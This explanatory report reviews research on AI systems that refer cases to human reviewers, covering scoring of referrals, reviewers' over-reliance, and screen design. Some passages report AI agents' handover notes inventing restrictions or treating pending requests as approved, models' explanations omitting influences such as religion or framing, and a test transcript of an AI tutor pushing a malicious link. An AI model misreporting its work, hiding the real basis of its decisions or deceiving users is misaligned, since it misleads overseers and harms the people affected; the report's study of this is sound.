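A summary can mislead a reviewer by including something that isn't in the file. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines notes that AI agents write when they hand over unfinished work. In the final test, 1.2% of one small model's notes and 2.4% of another's stated a restriction that the records didn't support, while 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively, stated an unsupported permission. In an earlier round, some notes described approval to delete one record as approval to delete others, or pending requests as approved. These figures are minimums, because the researchers read only the notes that a simple program had flagged. If 2% of referral notes contained such an error, an office with 200 referrals a month would get about four faulty notes a month, and a caseworker who relied on the note wouldn't notice the error.

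A slanted explanation is harder to detect when every statement in it is true. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models handled pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect. In one pair of loan applications, that difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

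Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. All seven models tested had at least one influence of this kind. The effects were mostly small, and the edits may sometimes have changed more than the researchers intended. But an office can't find such an influence by reading summaries one at a time, because each summary is plausible on its own.

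Newer models also leave out things that affect their decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Changing the framing of a report reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but only 20–68% of the explanations acknowledged the framing. The paper cautions that a changed number is easier to mention than a change in tone. When the Santander researchers reversed the order of the information and softened the language about risk, without altering any numbers, their older model also changed its decision in 33% of cases under the written policy and 26% with the fixed rules.

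Requiring a system to give reasons can change which cases it refers. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had a small Qwen model decide when to interrupt a group conversation. Without written reasoning, the model interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but the share of useful moments to speak that it missed rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. An office that adds explanations to an existing system should therefore measure its referrals again.

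### How to score a referral

A fair score has to charge for each referral. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, do this for AI agents that can ask a person for help. Each of their 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by itself. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap. The combined score is:

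2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its score is about 15%. Vague questions get no credit because the simulated person answers only questions that address a specific gap.

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%, both with a precision of 54%. Claude completed 91% of the tasks when it had all the information from the start and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing.

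The combined score gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit an office where a wrong refusal is much worse than a review. The office can instead set its own weights for these outcomes. Suppose two systems each process the same 100 test claims, and experts agree that 20 of them need human review. System A refers 50 claims, including all 20, and always gives "further review needed" as the reason. System B refers 20 claims, of which 16 need review, and correctly identifies the problem in 14. Instead of referring the other four that need review, it decides them itself and wrongly approves two.

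As before, a review costs £50 and a wrong approval £1,000. If the reason is missing or wrong, the caseworker spends another £25 of time working out what to look for. The caseworkers and systems make no other mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims needing a person that the system refers | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Referrals that need a person | 20 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Referrals with the right reason | 0 of 50 | 14 of 20 |
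| Cost of reviews and wrong approvals | £2,500 | £3,000 |
| Cost including time lost to poor reasons | £3,750 | £3,150 |

System A is cheaper only if the office ignores the time caseworkers lose. The office should still report the grade for reasons separately, because a single total would hide what needs fixing. System B needs to recognise more of the difficult claims, and System A needs to make fewer referrals and explain them.

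To grade the system's reasons, an expert can read a sample of referred files and write down what makes each one hard to decide before she sees the system's reason. A second person then checks whether the system identified the same problem and named what would settle the case, and whether the file supports every statement in the system's summary. Reasons from templates need a separate grade because they hid the model's performance in the Santander study.

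Judging whether a referral was necessary takes more care. If the system is 60% sure that a claim is valid and the caseworker approves it, the referral may still have been sensible. The office should therefore look at groups of similar referrals rather than single cases. It can record what the system would have decided, without showing this to the caseworker, and compare it with the correct outcome. If the system would have correctly decided 98% of the claims it refers for "unclear tenancy", most of those referrals probably aren't worth £50.

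The office can also test whether the stated reason affected the referral. If the reason is a missing fact, the method described in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) is to add that fact and ask the model again. For the housing claim, the office would add an employer's letter covering April and May to a copy of the file. If the system still refers the claim and gives the same reason, it isn't using the added evidence. If it gives a new reason, a caseworker should check whether that problem was already in the original file. The office should also add similar letters to claims that were referred for unrelated reasons. If the system approves those just as readily, it may be responding to the extra paperwork rather than to the gap in the wages.

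## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Even a well-explained referral prevents a wrong decision only if the caseworker gets the case right. If the case comes with a recommendation, she may accept it without much thought. In experiments, reviewers catch many wrong recommendations and miss many others. The catch rate varies widely; in one study, people caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another.

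### How researchers measure over-reliance

Since an override rate doesn't show how many wrong recommendations reviewers caught, researchers use cases with known answers.

The catch rate still doesn't show how much harm the wrong recommendations did. In the example office from the start, caseworkers missed 15 of 60 wrong recommendations, but they might have got some of those claims wrong without any recommendation. To find out, a study needs a second group that decides the same cases without AI. Suppose the two groups did as follows:

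| | Right with recommendations | Right without recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 claims where the recommendation is wrong | 45 | 50 |
| 140 claims where the recommendation is right | 133 | 115 |
| All 200 claims | 178 | 165 |

Caseworkers would have got 10 of the 60 claims wrong without the AI, so its wrong recommendations caused only 5 of the 15 errors. Its right recommendations prevented 18 errors, so the system helped overall. Without an unaided group for comparison, researchers might attribute all 15 errors to the AI. Readers would not see the 5 errors it caused if a study reported only the totals.

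Another method is to ask people for an answer before and after they see the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which used a version of this method. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the advice was wrong. That figure leaves out people who were wrong from the start, so it isn't the catch rate. The method may also change the behaviour it measures, since people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. A second look at a case can also improve an answer, with or without AI.

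Researchers can also give two groups the same advice, telling one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. This shows whether the AI label matters, but not whether both groups would have done better with no advice.

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure for a particular year and category "according to the AI", and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

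Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could only be spotted by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Checking one of the correct figures also required this knowledge, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Similarly, a caseworker might notice that an income of £1,250 has become £1,520 but miss that the system has counted income that the rules exclude.

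The researchers also tested whether people catch fewer errors when disagreeing takes more work. They required half the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the two groups were about equally accurate.

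An office that tracked only accuracy would therefore see no problem. But making corrections harder does more harm than good if a wrongly refused claimant loses her housing support, while an unnecessary correction wastes a few minutes. Many offices make corrections harder by requiring a written justification for changing a recommendation but not for accepting it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another correct them.

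A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing in the top 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. It also made little difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so early errors didn't make participants more careful.

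Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire on these at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. An office therefore can't assume that making its staff more sceptical would have the same effect.

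The study lacks two comparisons. As Beck and colleagues acknowledge, nobody read the tables without suggestions, so the 31% catch rate may reflect the difficulty of the rules as much as trust in the AI. The researchers also told everyone that the figures came from an AI, and participants might have accepted just as many errors from a person.

### Harsh marks and biased hiring

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the others, making it too lenient.

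When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the correct one if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient. The result for harsh marks is worrying for benefits and visas, where a harsh error means someone loses money or a visit they were entitled to.

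The label was only a small part of the problem, though. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers who believed it came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 points from the correct mark in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one. The suggested 5 may have influenced them, or they may have had reasons of their own, such as reluctance to give any student a 2. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because every group received a suggested mark.

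In the 2025 hiring experiment *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with CVs of similar quality. People who worked without AI, or with an AI that favoured no race, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, people chose the applicants it recommended up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant.

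As with the slanted loan explanations described earlier, nobody could have caught this bias by checking decisions one at a time, because choosing either of two equally good applicants is defensible. A reviewer may therefore do her job properly and still approve decisions that reflect the system's bias.

### Doctors and wrong advice

AI errors can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received advice containing clinically important errors that the researchers had inserted. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free advice.

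Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap between each group's two figures includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates the harm.

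In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first on their own. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

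In 48 instances, the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 instances where they judged that no passage supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it. Passages about the right disease or drug could apparently make a wrong answer look well founded.

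The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing passages at random. Harder questions may have had more convincing passages and also made doctors less confident. No group looked at the questions twice without AI, so some of the overall improvement may have come from the second look.

Doctors also reject good advice, and in this experiment that led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. In 171 instances the assistant was right when the doctor was initially wrong, and in 61 of them the doctor didn't adopt the right answer. Wrong advice led doctors to abandon a right answer 17 times. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among professional radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but extra information about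 the patient did.

### Does the help outweigh the harm?

A reviewer who misses some AI errors may still make better decisions than she would without AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI tended to do better than people without it. But on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people.

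Most of the newer trials with doctors fit that pattern. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested 70 clinicians who received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this and earlier trials, reports that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the clinicians weren't clearly better than the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a later trial, access to GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but slowed the doctors down.

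The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule against them by default, but it must first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the relevant lines from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases from Los Angeles with or without it, giving each student 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case.

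Across seven requirements, students working alone were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. Assisted students also spent 26% less time on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For each requirement, they accepted wrong recommendations in a few cases that unaided students got right, but correct recommendations raised their accuracy more than these errors lowered it.

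The gains were largest where the students had to search many pages for a fact. With the assistant, they made 62% fewer errors in checking the balance of the debt and 47% fewer in checking the date of the last payment. Accuracy hardly changed in checking whether the creditor had asked for more money than its complaint allowed, but students caught 17 of 18 defects instead of 11. They caught 12 of 19 defects involving the debtor's address instead of 13. These counts are small, so chance could have affected them a lot.

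The comparison may slightly favour the assistant, because the website marked as satisfied any requirement that a student hadn't reached after ten minutes. That would count against slower reviewers, who were more likely to be working without the assistant. The one-point advantage over the assistant alone could also be due to chance. Still, this study is better evidence about this kind of review than experiments with planted errors, because it had an unaided group, real files and a system that made its own mistakes.

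A trial at Yale University seems to be evidence against this. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do typical work tasks, alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On analytical tasks, people scored 3.52 alone and 4.34 with AI. More powerful models gave better answers on their own, and the best averaged over 6. But people who used the strongest models scored only about 4.35, no more than those who used weak ones. Merali concludes that people made the strongest models' work worse.

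The trial didn't test human review, however. Participants used a chatbot to help them do a task, and nobody gave them a finished answer to approve or correct. They may have asked the model for only part of the work, or given it less information than it had when it did the task alone. The result suggests that a better model doesn't automatically lead to better work, but it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch.

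### Why reviewers miss errors

One likely cause is that errors are rare. If nearly every recommendation is right, most checking only confirms this, and a busy reviewer has reason to do less of it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much checking is worthwhile. A reviewer should stop checking altogether when the share of wrong recommendations falls below:

k / (c − r)

Here k is the average number of minutes a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one, c is the number of minutes lost later if an error goes undetected, and r is the number of minutes it takes to fix an error once it is found. If k is 5, c is 600 and r is 10, the limit is about 0.85%.

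Above the limit, the best amount of checking still depends on how common errors are. Under Lijo's assumptions, if 30% of recommendations are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on each and will catch 97% of the errors. If only 3% are wrong, she should spend about 6 minutes and will catch 72%. Either way, 0.85% of all cases end up with an undetected error, so making the system's errors ten times rarer saves time but doesn't reduce the number that get through. If she believes errors are ten times rarer than they are but still checks, ten times as many get through.

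Lijo tested parts of this theory in an experiment, but the reviewers were AI models, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some support from an online fact-checking experiment, in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A referral rule based on uncertainty already misses confident errors, and this result suggests that reviewers may also check them least carefully when they do see them.

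Time pressure probably adds to the problem. Worledge and colleagues estimate that court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers examined, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. The law students who worked without AI rejected 8 of 11 such cases. They had more time than the attorneys, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so time can't explain the whole difference. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task caught more errors, after adjusting for their other characteristics, but this may only mean that careful people are slower.

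Reviewers may also feel that the decision isn't really theirs. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers how they saw the original grader. Their analysis attributes about 47% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to how responsible the grader seemed, and about 73% to how competent it seemed. These figures overlap, so they can't be added. They are also weak evidence of a cause, because teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark and may have been justifying it. The paper is inconsistent on competence, since it attributes the effect to a higher opinion of the AI's ability but elsewhere reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able.

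People and models can make the same mistakes. Suppose a caseworker and a model are each right about 80% of claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong about only 4% of claims, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if both tend to misjudge claims with misleading bank statements, they might both be wrong about 15% of claims. They would then agree on 90% of claims and be right about only 83% of those. The caseworker would feel reassured by the agreement, although it raises her chance of being right only from 80% to 83%.

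Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen themselves, although both come largely from the same image. More effort wouldn't necessarily help a reviewer who makes this kind of error, because nothing prompts her to look again. She needs information that the system didn't have, such as what a claimant says over the phone.

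### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations depends partly on their expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Inexperienced reviewers therefore benefit most from good recommendations but are also most easily misled by bad ones.

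But knowing about technology is different from knowing the subject. The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. An office that picks its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers might choose badly. Experiments also tend to test the wrong people for this question. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

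How easily a reviewer can check a recommendation matters at least as much. In the court study, the assistant quoted the line of the file that was supposed to meet the requirement, so a student could see whether it did. In the dermatology study, the cited passages came from textbooks and guidelines, and a doctor still had to work out whether they applied to the question. The citations helped the students verify the answer, but could give the doctors false confidence in it. For the housing claim, a link to the April bank statement would be more useful than a link to the rules on income.

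Explanations that reviewers can't check seem to help less. AI Consilium describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed how the AI had reached its answer.

The share of wrong recommendations also varies enormously between experiments:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Recommendations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
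| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | All (one per teacher) |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | 4 of the 7 that counted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 right ones |
| Chanda and colleagues | Doctors | About 14% of the questions available for the study |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | About 7% |

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure a catch rate. But if an office's system is wrong in 3% of cases, its caseworkers see about one error in every 33 files, and none of these experiments shows how well they would catch errors after months of that. They might become less watchful, as Lijo's calculation implies, but they might also learn where the system tends to go wrong, which participants can't do in a half-hour experiment.

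These experiments also didn't reproduce the stakes of real decisions. The online workers earned about £2, the teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and the doctors were treating fictional patients. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they might also push reviewers towards whichever answer is easier to defend. That could mean agreeing with the system if nobody gets blamed for doing so.

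An office therefore can't take its catch rate from any of these studies. It can measure its own by placing test cases with known errors in the queue. It should report the results separately for each kind of error, because an average of 75% could mean that caseworkers catch nearly every wrong number but hardly any misapplied rules.

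## What should the reviewer of a referred case see?

An office can choose what a caseworker sees when she opens a referred claim, including whether to show the AI's best guess. This choice matters most when the system refers a claim because of low confidence, since its guess is then least reliable. In the wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues, the AI was correct on 97.8% of the photographs it decided itself, but only 57.7% of those it referred.

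### Four versions of a screen

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs each from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether there was an animal in them. The AI had referred all 80. The researchers varied whether the screen stated this and whether it showed the AI's prediction, and each person saw 20 photographs in each of the four versions. They chose the photographs so that the AI was right about half of them. People's accuracy was as follows (the figures marked "about" are implied by averages in the paper):

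| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Screen doesn't mention the referral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Screen states that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the referral helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Showing them the prediction made them less accurate, whether or not they knew about the referral.

Wrong predictions lowered people's accuracy more than correct predictions raised it. Compared with seeing no information, seeing only the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI got right. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points on photographs the AI got wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

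The harm from wrong predictions was greater than the benefit from correct ones because wrong predictions could change a larger share of people's answers, not because people found them more convincing. Without seeing the prediction, people were already right about 66% of the photographs the AI had right, so a correct prediction could help only with the other 34%. They were right about 51% of the photographs the AI had wrong, and a wrong prediction could mislead them on any of those. In both cases, the prediction changed about one in six of the answers it could change.

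Whether a prediction helps on balance therefore depends on p, the share of referred cases that the AI has right. With these figures, showing it helps only if:

p × 5.1 > (1 − p) × 8.7

That requires the AI to be right at least 63% of the time. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it referred, and at that rate showing the prediction would still lower accuracy, but by less than one point.

The benefit of telling reviewers that the AI referred a case may not carry over to an office. Nobody told participants that the AI had referred every photograph, so they may have assumed that the photographs without the message were easy. Caseworkers who handle only referred claims already know that the system passed them on. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their exact results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

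### What people read into a missing prediction

When the AI's answer is hidden, reviewers may draw conclusions from its absence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for real past patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

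Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half of them saw the AI's score for all three diseases. For the others, the software hid the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and about 90% of the hidden scores were wrong. The results for those diagnoses were:

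| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% compared with 62%, could be due to chance, so a study that reported only accuracy might have concluded that hiding the scores solved the problem.

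The researchers suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease. Or the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, so that a patient with a high score for heart failure seemed to need no other explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between them. Clearer wording might fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require hiding all the scores until the clinician has considered every disease. Wording alone may not be enough, because before they started, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

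Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software at work and 2 points among those who had. This may be because people learn what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could also explain some of the difference from that baseline, though not the difference between the two groups that had AI.

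A benefits office could create the same problem with a screen that shows green ticks beside identity, tenancy and savings, but "the system defers to you" beside income. One caseworker might conclude that the system found nothing wrong with the income, and another that it found signs of fraud. A specific reason, such as "No wages in April or May. The form doesn't mention the gap", makes both guesses less likely.

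Missing answers can also change how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle. Everyone then got advice on the last two decisions. People who rated themselves as financially skilled switched to the AI's choice 53.3% of the time if advice had been missing earlier, and 38.2% if it hadn't. Among the others, the rate was 68.1% with missing advice and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

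The instructions may have contributed, because they told the first group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. All the advice was sound, so Wolczynski and colleagues couldn't test whether confident people would also accept more bad advice. An office that hides answers on referred claims should therefore check whether its caseworkers become less critical of recommendations on other claims.

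### Two possible answers

Another option is to show the reviewer the system's two most likely answers and let them choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this after testing whether referral improved accuracy at all. They used questions on general knowledge, long stories, logic and science, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, while the majority answer among the people who tried each question was correct 49.9% of the time.

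Letting people decide some of the questions on which the model had low confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect referral would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the deception transcripts, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

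The second test used 122 questions on which the model was least confident. Individuals were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% when they saw the model's two candidate answers with brief explanations. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time. Groups benefited less because their majority votes were already right 35.2% of the time without help; with it, they were right 38.5% of the time.

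Most of the improvement came from questions that the model answered correctly, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Even when the model's own answer was wrong, people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time, and they were then right only 22% of the time. Those who rejected the suggestions did slightly better, at 28.9%.

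People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. An office that shows two possible outcomes could put them in random order, although Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this helps.

These results differ from those from the wildlife photographs, where showing the prediction made people less accurate. This is probably because people in that experiment were better than the AI on the cases they saw, while people here were worse. The participants here weren't specialists, and some of the questions would challenge a scientist. An experienced caseworker reading a housing claim may be more accurate than the AI, and so have more to lose from a wrong suggestion.

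### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also find the relevant parts of the file without proposing an outcome. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of showing an AI's work to people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They focused on 280 sentences about which the checking AI had low confidence. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly.

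People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing search results and selected quotations, with no verdict or reasoning, raised this to 73.3%, the only clear improvement in overall accuracy from any display. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the hidden verdict was wrong, people who saw the quotations were right 64.0% of the time, no worse than the 61.5% for people working alone.

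Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing search results without selected quotations, or the AI's arguments for two opposing verdicts, made little difference. The benefit seems to have come from selecting the right passages.

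Jain and colleagues then combined the AI's confident verdicts with people's majority votes on the sentences it was unsure about. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when people voted without help and 91.3% when they had the quotations. Practice may explain part of this difference, because people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, when people had more experience, the quotations no longer helped, and a display with the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. An office that tests a new display only on trainees could therefore choose one that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

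Other studies also support showing evidence rather than explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI-generated answers and found that retrieved passages generally helped. Explanations written by a language model made people accept the answers more often and trust the AI more. People judged longer answers, such as lists and summaries, most accurately when they had the whole document, although the differences may have been due to chance. A caseworker should therefore be able to open the full bank statement as well as the highlighted lines.

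People don't always read the evidence shown next to a verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who trust the AI more may therefore be less likely to notice when the evidence contradicts its verdict.

The main risk of this approach is that the system leaves out the passage that matters. Xu and colleagues tested a related method, in which the model split each question into smaller ones, asked people for help with those it was unsure about, and combined the answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got all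 17 low-confidence deception questions wrong, while majority votes by people working alone got 9 right.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

An office that wants its caseworkers to see the system's answer can ask for their own decision first. *From Evidence to Decision* describes this and three other ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer: showing the answer only on request, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and giving an explanation without the answer.

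Deciding before seeing the AI's advice protects people from bad advice but also makes them reject good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's initial judgement, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, but accepted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right.

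Suppose a caseworker and a system disagree on 100 claims, and each is right on 50 of them. Without seeing the system's answers, she would get 50 right. If she sees them and behaves like the people in those datasets, she keeps 40 of her 50 right answers and corrects 17 of her 50 wrong ones, for a total of 57. Showing her the system's answers would make her less accurate if the system were right in fewer than about 37% of their disagreements, which could be the case on referred claims that an experienced caseworker handles well.

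The reviewer's confidence also affects whether she takes the AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people seem to have resisted good advice as well as bad.

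The method takes longer, because the caseworker has to reach a decision before she gets any help. Even the 30-second wait would add 100 minutes a month for 200 referred claims. The order may matter less for experts, since the clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial benefited from AI opinions whether they saw them before or after forming their own.

An office could also show a second opinion beside the system's answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which always showing one reduced over-reliance on the system but increased under-reliance, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. Letting people request opinions from their peers sometimes reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

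### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose that the reviewer never see the AI's answer. She and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer either.

The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 existing human judgements. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 points. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

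The paper includes formulas for the accuracy of both methods. Let h be the share of cases that people get right on their own and a the share that the AI gets right. Let t be the share of right advice that people accept when they initially disagree, and f the share of wrong advice they accept. Then:

- Independent judgements: h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h
- Advice: h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × a × t

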